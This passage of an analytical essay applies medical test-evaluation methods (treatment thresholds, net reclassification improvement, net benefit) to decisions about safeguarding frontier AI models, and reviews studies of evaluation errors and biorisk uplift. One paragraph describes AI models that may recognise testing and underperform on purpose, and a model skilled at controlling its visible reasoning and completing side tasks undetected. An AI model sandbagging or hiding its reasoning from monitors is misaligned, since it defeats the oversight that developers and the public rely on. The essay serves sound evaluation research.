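The same calculation applies to holding a model back, with larger figures for both the gain and the cost. But the test has to measure the ability that matters for the stronger option. The example assumes that one threshold matters for both decisions, whereas developers' policies usually tie stronger protections to a higher threshold. Claude Mythos 5.1's high score on the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, is useful evidence on CB-1 but much weaker evidence on CB-2, which requires a model that can stand in for a world-leading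 specialist. If every new model scores above a benchmark's cut-off, including harmless ones, the benchmark's specificity is zero and its result cannot inform the decision.

### Choosing who gets the model first

A developer can also choose the order in which people get access. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) study this choice for models that are good at finding security flaws. In their game, an AI lab sets a release policy, and then a defender races to fix flaws in some software before an attacker exploits them. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the published patch.

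The lab can release the new model to both sides at once, withhold it from both for all 48 weekly rounds of the game, or give it to the defender first and to everyone after a fixed number of weeks. The lab loses something for each week it withholds the model from the attacker.

Releasing a model to both sides at once helps the defender little, because the attacker speeds up too. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and the defender's losses hardly change. A head start does help the defender. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the lab's best policy in the main version of the game is to give defenders 24 weeks alone with the new model, which makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than immediate public release would.

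Landolt and colleagues tested whether a better capability evaluation would change the lab's choice. Because they didn't know exactly how capable the models were, they asked a panel of five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1, to estimate weekly success rates from benchmark results. Then, for each of four steps from one model to the next, they drew 150 sets of capabilities from the panel's range of uncertainty and solved the game again for each set.

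For every step, a limited pre-release was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws. The median head start varied from 11 to 25 weeks. So within this game, knowing the capabilities more precisely would rarely change whether the lab should pre-release, but it would often change how long the pre-release should last.

For the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, for example, the best pre-release window had a median of 11 weeks and fell between 2 and 15 weeks in the middle 80% of draws. A lab that chose 11 weeks when 2 would have been best would delay public release nine weeks too long. At the game's delay cost of 0.05 a week, that wastes at most about 0.45, where 1 is the damage from exploiting a completely unpatched flaw for a week. The defender's average gain from a pre-release at this step is 1.31, before subtracting the cost of delay. Avoiding the mistake would justify some testing, though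 perhaps not a very expensive test.

The best pre-release window depends as much on other assumptions as on capability. For the Mythos Preview step, it is 12 weeks if the two sides are racing over one flaw and 24 weeks if they are racing over two. In a separate example with made-up capabilities, a limited window is best only if the cost of delay falls within a certain band, and Landolt and colleagues chose their main value for that cost from inside the band. For the Mythos Preview step, however, a pre-release was preferable at every delay cost they examined, so that choice does not explain the preference there.

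If a lab will pre-release a model regardless of the evaluation's result, it may not need to finish the evaluation first. Even an 11-week head start leaves time for the bottleneck assessments described by the Frontier Model Forum, which usually take no more than a couple of weeks. The lab could give a small group of defenders access, continue testing, and then decide how long the head start should be. This would depart from the game, in which the lab commits to a length at the start, and it would be sensible only if the lab is confident that early users won't misuse or leak the model.

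The game covers only models that have already cleared the lab's threshold for deployment, and it leaves out safeguards such as classifiers. A finding of extreme danger therefore can't lead the lab to withhold the model or add safeguards, the responses one would most want. The game also doesn't apply easily to biological weapons, because nobody can develop a vaccine and protect a population in the nine weeks in which software users can install a patch.

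### Disputed numbers and rare disasters

The threshold approach needs a value for p, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous, and experts may disagree about it. In the invented case, an expert who puts p at 10% should want the test, while one who puts it at 30% should think it a waste of money. Testing may not settle their disagreement, since current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a harmful capability, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

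Habbema's remedy is to vary the assumptions and see whether the recommended action changes. That works well if every plausible value of p leads to the same action. If different values lead to different actions, a developer might prefer to use a range for p, such as 5% to 30%, rather than a single number. But *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem about free evidence does not hold in general under the plausible theories of how to decide with imprecise probabilities.

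B is even harder to estimate. If it were 995 instead of 95, with everything else the same, the developer should safeguard any model with more than a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, and testing to see whether safeguards could be removed would stop being worthwhile once that chance reached about 2%. A moderately accurate test therefore does less to justify removing safeguards when the feared catastrophe is worse.

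The threshold also depends on whose gains and costs are counted. The public would suffer most of the harm from a biological attack, while the developer pays for the safeguards and loses customers to them. A developer that counted only a tenth of B would wait until p was above 34% before safeguarding a model, instead of 5%. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) includes a term for how a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of disease, so that the threshold reflects the patient's own values, but with AI, the people at risk don't make the decision. Even doctors, who have had decades to work on the problem, have no agreed way to set the treatment threshold, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*.

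Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome twice, which can happen when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent. The equivalent for AI would be to call a model dangerous only if somebody will use it to cause a catastrophe. If p already includes the chance of an attack, B should not include it again. Here, "dangerous" means above a capability threshold, so many dangerous models may never cause a disaster, and B has to be an average that includes them.

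*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* justifies maximising expected value on the grounds that a doctor makes many decisions over a career, so this strategy produces the most good outcomes overall. That justification is weaker for a frontier developer, which releases perhaps a handful of major models a year, and for which one catastrophe could outweigh everything it gains from the other models. The developer might also make the same mistake with each model, because it uses the same tests. A cautious developer could therefore reasonably keep safeguards on a model whose probability of danger is below C/(B + C), and ask for a much more sensitive test before removing them.

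## How are reclassified models counted and weighed?

The calculations so far concern a single model. Judging a testing policy requires adding up its effects over many models, including those the developer would have treated the same way without a test.

Medical statisticians face this problem whenever researchers propose adding a new blood test or scan to the risk factors doctors already use. Their most popular measure has been the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a prediction method gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who will fall ill than to one who won't. But the AUC hardly changes once the existing method is fairly good. *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker* (Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2008) describes a study in which two extra risk factors raised the AUC for heart disease in women only from 0.805 to 0.808, although about 30%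 of the women moved to a different risk category.

Counting the moves isn't enough either, because some of them are mistakes. Suppose a new method moves 100 people from the 10–20% risk category to the category above 20%, and 25 of them later fall ill. The new category fits the group as a whole, but Pencina and colleagues would consider 25 people better placed and 75 worse placed. They therefore count moves separately for people who later fall ill and people who don't. For AI, the corresponding groups are dangerous and harmless models.

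### A thousand invented models

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are harmless. The baseline rule, such as a compute threshold, flags 180 of the dangerous models and 320 of the harmless ones. The developer then runs every model through the test from the earlier invented case, which has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The test's errors don't depend on whether the rule flagged a model, so it catches 80% of the dangerous models in both the flagged and unflagged groups.

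| | Dangerous models (200) | Harmless models (800) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worrying result | 144 | 32 |
| Flagged, reassuring result | 36 | 288 |
| Unflagged, worrying result | 16 | 48 |
| Unflagged, reassuring result | 4 | 432 |

The test detects 160 of the 200 dangerous models, but the rule had already flagged 144 of those 160, so only 16 can gain safeguards because of the test.

The effect of the other results depends on what the developer may do with them. Under an add-only rule, the developer adds safeguards to unflagged models with worrying results but never removes them from flagged models. The 16 dangerous models gain safeguards, as do 48 harmless ones. Under an add-or-remove rule, the developer also removes safeguards from every flagged model with a reassuring result, so 36 dangerous models and 288 harmless ones lose them.

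### Net reclassification improvement

Pencina and colleagues summarise such a table in one number, the net reclassification improvement (NRI):

NRI = (share of dangerous models moving up − share of dangerous models moving down) + (share of harmless models moving down − share of harmless models moving up).

For the add-only rule, this is 16/200 − 48/800 = +0.02. For the add-or-remove rule, it is (16 − 36)/200 + (288 − 48)/800 = −0.10 + 0.30 = +0.20.

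By this measure, the add-or-remove rule is ten times as good. But it leaves 40 dangerous models without safeguards, twice as many as the baseline rule. The sum doesn't show this because the improvement among harmless models outweighs the deterioration among dangerous ones. Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, list this kind of masking among the criticisms of the NRI they summarize. Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, advises researchers always to report the two parts separately.

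People also often misread the NRI as a percentage because it looks like one. The add-only rule's +0.02 doesn't mean that 2% more models get the right treatment. The rule moves 16 models correctly and 48 wrongly, so 32 fewer get the right treatment than before. The NRI is positive only because 16 is a larger share of 200 than 48 is of 800.

Another weakness is that the result depends on how many categories there are and where their boundaries lie. If a company split one tier of safeguards into two, some models that had stayed within that tier would count as moving, even if the difference in protection were trivial. The original measure also counts a move up two tiers the same as a move up one. Cook recommends fixing the categories in advance, which seems especially wise when the same company sets the boundaries and publishes the score.

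Some researchers avoid categories and count every rise or fall in a person's estimated risk, however small. This category-free version can be large even when the new marker carries no information, as Kerr and colleagues showed in work that Enserro and Miller cite. Cook adds that neither version is a "proper scoring rule", a measure on which no forecast can be expected to beat the true probabilities. A useless marker can therefore appear to help, which often happens when the estimated probabilities were already inaccurate.

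Statistical significance does little to prevent misreading the NRI. *A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement* reports that an NRI below 0.01 can still be significant, and that researchers have criticised both the usual test and the formula behind it.

### Net benefit

The main alternative, net benefit, makes the relative cost of the two errors explicit. McGeechan, Macaskill and colleagues (2014), in *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures*, give the formula as

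net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p_t/(1 − p_t).

Here n is the number of models, a true positive is a dangerous model with safeguards, and a false positive is a harmless model with safeguards. The threshold for applying safeguards, p_t, is 5% in the earlier case, so p_t/(1 − p_t) is 1/19. Nineteen harmless models with safeguards therefore cancel out one dangerous model with safeguards.

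| Rule | Dangerous models with safeguards | Harmless models with safeguards | Net benefit per 1,000 models | Change from baseline | NRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 180 | 320 | 163.2 | – | – |
| Add only | 196 | 368 | 176.6 | +13.5 | +0.02 |
| Add or remove | 160 | 80 | 155.8 | −7.4 | +0.20 |

The add-only rule's +13.5 equals the benefit of safeguarding 13.5 more dangerous models with no false alarms. Under the add-or-remove rule, the developer would have done better not to test, even though 304 of the 388 reclassifications are correct. This is because most of the correct ones remove some unnecessary protection from a harmless model, while 36 of the wrong ones remove protection from a dangerous model.

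A perfect rule would have a net benefit of 200, so no test, however accurate, could add more than 36.8 to this baseline.

The formula leaves out the cost of testing. In the earlier case each test cost 0.5, so 1,000 tests would cost as much as 5.3 dangerous models left without safeguards. But the developer does not need to test the 500 flagged models under the add-only rule, since no result would change their treatment. Testing the other 500 costs as much as 2.6 such dangerous models, which leaves a gain of about 10.8.

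### Why the two measures disagree

When the only choice is between safeguards and no safeguards, the NRI equals the change in the whole rule's sensitivity plus the change in its specificity. The baseline rule catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 60% of harmless ones. The add-or-remove rule catches 80% and clears 90%, so the NRI adds a 10-point loss in sensitivity to a 30-point gain in specificity.

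But the NRI gives equal credit for a percentage point of sensitivity, which is 2 dangerous models, and a percentage point of specificity, which is 8 harmless ones. This implies that leaving a dangerous model without safeguards is only 4 times as bad as safeguarding a harmless one. With B = 95 and C = 5, it is 19 times as bad.

The figure of 4 is the ratio of harmless models to dangerous ones, not a weight that anyone chose. Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues (2011), in *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, warn that this hidden weighting can mislead when it makes no clinical sense.

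The hidden weighting also makes the NRI depend on which models the developer counts. Suppose the developer adds to the table 1,000 small, harmless models that the rule never flags and the test always clears. The add-only rule's NRI rises to about +0.05 and the add-or-remove rule's falls to about +0.03, so the add-only rule now looks better. Yet no model's treatment has changed, and neither has the total net benefit of each rule, although the net benefit per 1,000 models halves because there are now twice as many models.

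McGeechan and colleagues found a similar disagreement in simulated patients. They generated 1,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each combination of an existing prediction method and a new marker, and assumed that doctors would treat anyone whose ten-year risk exceeded 20%. The NRI and net benefit diverged when the average risk was above the treatment threshold or the existing method was strong, and otherwise behaved similarly. In the main scenario, an NRI with two cut-offs was highest in populations whose average risk was above the threshold, where the gain in years of life without a heart attack or stroke fell below zero.

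The invented models are well inside that region, with an average risk of 20% and a threshold of 5%. The baseline rule is also fairly strong. The same should be true wherever the models a developer flags are quite likely to be dangerous and missing a danger is much worse than adding a needless safeguard.

Giving the NRI's two parts different weights can fix it. Rapsomaniki and colleagues point out that the weighted NRI is equivalent to net benefit when there are two categories and the weights match the treatment threshold. In that case, there is little reason to prefer the NRI, except that some readers already know it.

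The two approaches give different results even for the 100 people who moved to the category above 20%. If doctors treat anyone whose risk exceeds 20%, each needless treatment counts a quarter as much as a correct one. The move then brings 25 correct treatments and 75 needless ones, a net gain of 25 − 75/4, or about 6 correct treatments. Treating the 100 is therefore the better decision, even though most of them won't fall ill, as Pencina and colleagues point out.

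### How much worse does a missed danger have to be?

The judgment against the add-or-remove rule depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a needless safeguard. Compared with the baseline rule, the add-or-remove rule leaves 20 more dangerous models without safeguards and spares 240 harmless ones. It is therefore better if a missed danger is less than 12 times (240/20) as bad as a needless safeguard. This corresponds to requiring safeguards only when the probability of danger is above about 7.7%.

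That ratio is not outlandish. Cook calculates that a 7.5% threshold, which guidelines suggest as a starting point for statins, implies a ratio of about 12 to 1 for heart disease. Someone who applied the same ratio to dangerous AI models would be nearly indifferent between the two rules. The case for a much higher ratio is that one missed model could harm a great many people.

If the developer could also choose the add-only rule, the add-or-remove rule has to beat that as well as the baseline. Removal takes safeguards from 36 dangerous models and 288 harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if a missed danger is less than 8 times as bad as a needless safeguard. If a missed danger is between 8 and 12 times as bad, the add-or-remove rule is better than not testing but worse than using the same test only to add safeguards, so an evaluation programme could look successful while its removals were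 doing harm.

Since people disagree about the ratio, statisticians often plot a decision curve, which shows each rule's net benefit over a range of thresholds. It usually includes the options of treating everyone and treating no one. A few points from the curve for the 1,000 models, with the best of the four rules in bold, are:

| Threshold | How many times worse a missed danger is | Safeguard all | Baseline | Add only | Add or remove |
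|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | **196.0** | 178.4 | 194.2 | 159.6 |
| 5% | 19 | 157.9 | 163.2 | **176.6** | 155.8 |
| 10% | 9 | 111.1 | 144.4 | **155.1** | 151.1 |
| 20% | 4 | 0 | 100.0 | 104.0 | **140.0** |
| 30% | 2.3 | −142.9 | 42.9 | 38.3 | **125.7** |

The add-only rule is the best of these for any ratio between 8 and 108. Above 108, the developer should safeguard every model, because the 4 dangerous ones that both the rule and the test miss matter more than 432 needless sets of safeguards. Below 3, adding safeguards after a worrying result does more harm than good, since three out of four models that gain them are harmless.

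At a threshold of 20%, which is also the share of dangerous models, the two testing rules gain 4 and 40 over the baseline. Dividing these gains by the 200 dangerous models gives the two NRIs, 0.02 and 0.20. The NRI is therefore one point on the decision curve, and probably few people worried about catastrophes would choose that threshold.

An evaluation that is much too inaccurate to justify removing safeguards can still be well worth running to decide when to add them. Suppose the test's errors aren't independent of the trigger, because the dangerous models that fall below a compute threshold are unusual in ways that also confuse the testers. At a ratio of 19 and with the same false alarms, the add-only rule still does better than the baseline if the test catches just 3 of the 20 unflagged dangerous models, a sensitivity of 15%. To justify removal, the test could miss no more than 15 of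 the 180 flagged dangerous models, which requires a sensitivity of nearly 92%.

Net benefit is reliable only if the threshold is right. Rapsomaniki and colleagues describe a hypothetical treatment so cheap and effective that everyone should have it, but which a guideline reserves for people at high risk. A prediction method that exaggerates everyone's risk would then score better than an accurate one, because it would lead doctors to treat more people. A developer that set its threshold too high would be misled in the other direction. If it counted only a tenth of the harm, its threshold would be 34%, and the add-or-remove rule would appear to gain 106 per 1,000 models. With the full harm included, the same rule loses 7.4 per 1,000.

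### A significant NRI with little behind it

A recent heart study shows how much the measures can differ on real data. In *Expression of nucleotide-binding oligomerization domain-like receptor protein 1*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured NLRP1, a protein involved in inflammation, in the blood of 245 people who had just had a heart attack. Over the next six months, 59 of them had another serious problem, such as a stroke, a second heart attack or a return to hospital with heart failure. Doctors already have three good blood markers for predicting such events, so Qian and colleagues examined whether NLRP1 improved on them.

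The category-free NRI was 0.315 and statistically significant (p = 0.037), although its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.020 to 0.617. The integrated discrimination improvement was 0.000 (p = 0.834). It measures how much a new marker widens the gap in average estimated risk between people who have an event and people who don't. On the decision curve, the predictions with and without NLRP1 had similar net benefits at most thresholds, with a modest gain from NLRP1 between roughly 10% and 35%.

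All of these results can be correct at once. The category-free NRI counts a rise in a patient's estimated risk from 30% to 30.1% the same as a rise from 30% to 60%. If the two groups of patients contributed equally, an NRI of 0.315 would mean that estimated risk moved in the right direction for about 58% of patients and in the wrong direction for 42%. When the changes in estimated risk are tiny, the averages stay about the same and few patients cross a treatment threshold.

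This version of the NRI has no risk categories, so it can't show that many patients moved into more appropriate ones, although Qian and colleagues interpret it as a sign that they did. They also emphasise that the AUC rose from 0.718 for NLRP1 alone to 0.822 for all four markers together, but this rise shows what the three established markers add to NLRP1. Adding NLRP1 to the predictions changed the AUC by between −0.007 and +0.060 in ten subgroups of patients, and three of the changes were significant.

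The modest gain on the decision curve may be real, and it might help a doctor who would act at a risk of around 20%. But these patients all came from one hospital, and Qian and colleagues call for larger studies elsewhere.

An AI benchmark could easily produce the same pattern by slightly raising the estimated risk of most dangerous models and slightly lowering that of most harmless ones, without moving any of them past the threshold at which the developer changes its safeguards. The category-free NRI would be high even though the benchmark's marginal contribution would be zero.

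### When a test is used to withhold treatment

Removing protection after a reassuring test seems to work in one well-documented case from cardiology. American guidelines from 2013 greatly increased the number of healthy people eligible for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. A CT scan can detect calcium in the arteries of the heart, a sign of disease there. Because so many people were already eligible, Nasir, Bittencourt and colleagues (2015), in *Implications of Coronary Artery Calcium Testing Among Statin Candidates*, argued that the scan would be more useful for limiting treatment than for finding more people to treat.

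MESA, a long-running American study, scanned its participants at the start and followed them for about ten years. In an analysis of 4,758 of them, the guidelines recommended statins for 2,377 and suggested considering them for another 589. Of these 2,966 eligible people, 1,316 (44%) had no calcium. The published counts of heart attacks, strokes and related deaths are enough to fill in a reclassification table for a rule that withholds statins from everyone without calcium.

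| Eligible people | Had an event (218) | Had no event (2,748) |
|---|---|---|
| No calcium, so no statin | 53 | 1,263 |
| Some calcium, so statin as before | 165 | 1,485 |

The rule takes statins away from 24% of the people who went on to have an event and from 46% of those who didn't, which gives an NRI of about +0.22. Net benefit also improves by about 17 per 1,000 eligible people at the guidelines' 7.5% threshold. It improves by about 4.5 even at a 5% threshold, where a missed case counts 19 times as much as a needless prescription. The invented AI case uses the same 19-to-1 weighting, but removal does harm there.

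Judged by this table, the scan has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 46%, both worse than those of the invented AI test. The scan can still justify removing protection, while the AI test can't, because the people eligible for protection started at a much lower risk and barely qualified for it. Only 7.3% of them had an event, and among those without calcium the figure was 4.0%, which is below both thresholds. In the AI case, 36% of flagged models are dangerous, and among those that then get a reassuring result, 11% still are, more than twice the threshold of 5%.

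The same pattern appears within MESA. Among people without diabetes whose estimated ten-year risk was above 20%, about a quarter had no calcium, but their event rate was still 11.7 per 1,000 people per year. This is well above the guidelines' threshold, so a clear scan shouldn't stop them from taking statins. Among people with an estimated risk below 5%, doctors would have to scan about 25 to find one whose treatment might change. The scan is useful mainly for people between these two groups, where it could move 49% below the level at which the guidelines suggest statins.

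Nasir and colleagues also estimated how withholding the drugs would affect health, assuming that statins prevent 30% of events. Among people for whom the guidelines recommended statins, doctors would have to treat 64 people without calcium for ten years to prevent one event, but only 28 people with calcium. Under the same assumption, withholding statins from all 1,316 eligible people without calcium would lead to about 16 more events. Whether that is acceptable depends on how people feel about taking a pill every day for a decade, and the guidelines leave that decision to patients and their doctors.

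Later guidelines incorporated much of this argument. According to *Clinical Applications of Cardiac Computed Tomography*, they consistently associate a score of zero with a lower risk category and with delaying drug treatment. *Evolution of Coronary Calcium Screening for Assessment of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* describes the MESA analysis as essential evidence for the change.

There are still reasons for caution. The share of people the scan reclassifies depends on who gets it. *The Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis-Calcium Score Improves Statin Treatment Allocation* studied a smaller group, in which only 29% of people with an estimated risk of 7.5% or more had no calcium, compared with 41% of the MESA participants for whom the guidelines recommended statins. The MESA participants and their doctors also knew the scan results, so people with calcium may have taken more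 care of themselves, which would make the scan look less informative than it is. Nobody in the study received or went without statins because of the rule, and Nasir and colleagues say that only a direct comparison of the two strategies could show which leads to better health.

The researchers could at least fill in the table, because they followed people for ten years and saw who had a heart attack or stroke. An AI developer knows which models it flagged and which results worried it, but it has no comparable record of which models were really dangerous. It also has far fewer than 1,000 frontier models to count.

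## How often do evaluations misjudge a model?

Nobody knows how often evaluations misjudge a model, because there is no agreed way to establish that a model is dangerous. The sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.9 in the earlier calculations are invented. To measure the real values, researchers would need a collection of models they already knew to be dangerous or harmless. They can't get one by asking novices to build a real weapon. Watching what happens after release doesn't help much either, since a dangerous model may cause no disaster because its safeguards held, or because none of its users wanted to cause one.

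Researchers therefore test people and models on safe stand-ins for dangerous tasks, but performance on a stand-in doesn't always predict performance on the real task. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) also criticise the small samples and missing control groups in existing studies of how much AI could help attackers.

There is evidence of individual errors, but missed abilities are easier to prove than false alarms. When a better method gets a model to do something it had failed to do before, the first test clearly missed an ability. Proving a false alarm would require showing that no one could use the model to cause severe harm, which no experiment can do. The public record would therefore contain more proven misses than proven false alarms even if false alarms were more common.

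### Missed abilities

Testers can easily miss an ability by not trying hard enough to draw it out. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the memory set aside for its data. When researchers on Project Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use this case to argue that evaluations can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

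A developer with a 50% cut-off, for example, would have cleared GPT-4 Turbo after the first test and flagged it after the second. But that model is now old, and exploiting flaws in a benchmark is very different from causing severe harm. The case shows how wrong a score can be, but it can't be used to estimate how often dangerous models are cleared.

To assess misuse, testers only have to draw out more of a model's capabilities than the people who might misuse it could. They have an advantage because they can use versions of the model without safety training, or train it further on dangerous tasks, but they lose much of that advantage if somebody steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart expect testers to outdo amateurs but perhaps not states. If so, testers should be less likely to miss dangerous capabilities for CB-1 than for CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams.

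A model might also recognise that it is being tested and underperform on purpose. More training can bring out the hidden ability if humans can supply good examples of the task, but not if the ability exceeds what humans can demonstrate. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found no instances of deliberate underperformance. But it also found that Mythos 5.1 was among Anthropic's most capable models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected, so a clean monitoring record is less reassuring than it would be for a weaker model.

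### Why detection can lag

Testers can also find a danger late because they have too few tests at the right level. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how this happens. It places all dangerous abilities on one scale, aims each test at a level on that scale, and estimates an AI model's danger as the highest level that any test detects.

In this model, a test aimed above the AI's true level always fails, so the estimate is never too high. It is usually too low, because the tests closest to the true level may miss the ability, and the estimate then comes from the next closest test that succeeds.

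Suppose a developer wants to know whether an AI has passed a threshold y*, and its true level is y. Tests aimed below y* can't reveal this, and tests aimed above y fail. Only the tests in between count, and there are few of them when the AI has only just passed the threshold. If r(u) is the rate at which tests detect danger at level u, the probability that they all miss it is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

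If the rate is a constant k and the AI is d units past the threshold, the probability that the tests miss it is e^(−kd). For an AI one unit past the threshold, that probability is 61% when k = 0.5 and 14% when k = 2.

Bova and colleagues illustrate the consequences on a danger scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by one unit per time step. Their figures are consistent with detection rates of 2 for strong tests and 0.5 for weak ones.

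| Testing | Average delay in steps, if the tests detect the crossing | Chance that they never detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | 0.5 | Almost none |
| Weak at every level | 1.5 | Just under 10% |
| Strong up to level 6, then very weak | Just under 0.5 | About 10% |
| Weak up to level 6, then very weak | 1.27 | 40% |
| Strong or weak up to level 6, then very weak, with the threshold moved above 6 | Around 1 | Over 80% |

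Tests that work well at low capability levels don't help determine whether a model has reached a higher threshold, as the last row shows. Developers can face this problem when they run out of harder tests. Anthropic didn't run its older automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them and the scores no longer provided much evidence.

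In the model, an evaluation's sensitivity also depends on how far an AI is past the threshold. Strong tests reach the invented sensitivity of 0.8 once an AI is 0.8 units past the threshold, but weak tests reach that figure only at 3.2 units. A developer therefore catches a smaller share of the dangerous AIs that are only slightly past the threshold, and a successor released a few months after a borderline AI may be one of these.

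Competition can make the lag worse. Companies that want to release first keep testing short and invest less in tests for dangers that have not yet appeared. The estimate may then stay accurate for some time before falling well behind, after people have come to trust it. Bova and colleagues note that when METR tested OpenAI's o1 before release, it had far fewer resources than the amount it had called conservative in its own example protocol. A developer facing a deadline may also dismiss a genuine warning as a false positive, which will be hard to disprove as long as nobody can establish which models are dangerous.

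These numbers are illustrative, so they don't give a real miss rate. Bova and colleagues found it hard to work out detection rates from actual evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation. They also assumed there were no false positives, to keep the mathematics manageable, so a developer can't use their model to decide how many false positives to accept in exchange for fewer misses.

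### Question sets and false alarms

False alarms are most likely when a test is much easier than causing the harm it stands for. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research institute Epoch AI, examined the biology evaluations of eight AI companies. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. By June 2025, models had beaten human experts on most of the publicly described sets and were approaching perfect scores.

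Some of these questions had little to do with what an attacker would face. ProtocolQA, for example, asks a model to find errors deliberately added to a published laboratory protocol, but an attacker could just read the original. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative, because it covers practical troubleshooting that virologists find hard, and in 2025 models had not yet saturated it. It has since become less useful for telling models apart. On the updated version, Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all scored between 0.55 and 0.59, far above the human experts' average.

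Ho and Berg argue that a low score on these benchmarks is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. Barnett and Thiergart trust successes more than failures, but they are discussing a different inference. A success proves that the model can answer the questions, but Ho and Berg worry that the answers may not get anyone through the physical work. A failure is reassuring if the questions are easier than the real task, but only if the testers got the model to do its best, which Barnett and Thiergart doubt.

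Outsiders often can't check either inference. In one trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's threshold was five times a baseline of 25%, or 125%, which would be impossible to reach if scores stopped at 100%. The published description didn't give the range of possible scores. Withholding some details prevents attackers from learning too much, but Ho and Berg doubt that this explains all the omissions.

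They concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in using its ASL-3 protections for Opus 4, because the evaluations made the danger plausible and nobody could rule it out.

### What happened in a real laboratory

The laboratory trial that CSIS cites directly tested whether AI helps novices with the physical work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Participants received goals but no protocols,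 and had to work out which materials they needed. Assessors didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus that researchers use for gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

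There were some signs of a benefit. With AI, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, though this difference fell just short of significance (P = 0.059). A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). But on the DNA task, the models frequently gave people the wrong sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

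OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by one of the researchers behind the trial (METR, 2026). Despite that score, the novices in the trial were far from able to do a virologist's work.

AI helped novices much more when the work stayed on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices several of the same models and up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison, though the experts had no AI and at most 30 minutes per question. The study had only 57 participants, but the contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that physical work was a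 large part of what held novices back.

The models often did better on their own than the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Trials with novices can therefore underestimate how much the same model would help a more practised user.

### Why the trial doesn't settle the danger of 2026 models

The laboratory trial doesn't show that the models of 2026 are safe, because no participant used them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case even for 2025, since users with more skill or better tools could get more out of a model.

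The trial could also have missed a substantial effect because so few people finished the three tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given how few people finished without AI, the trial had about a 64% chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success and a 27% chance of missing a tripling. Evaluations rarely come with estimates of how often they would miss an effect. Earlier trials, some with only eight to ten participants, were probably more likely to miss one.

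How reassuring the trial is, even about the models it tested, depends on how large an effect would be a safety concern. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest such effect, for example a fivefold improvement, because missing it is worse than raising a false alarm. By that standard, the trial is fairly reassuring about the mid-2025 models, since the upper end of the interval is 2.62. But it can't rule out a doubling, which may already be too much. Fivefold may be a lax limit. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect.

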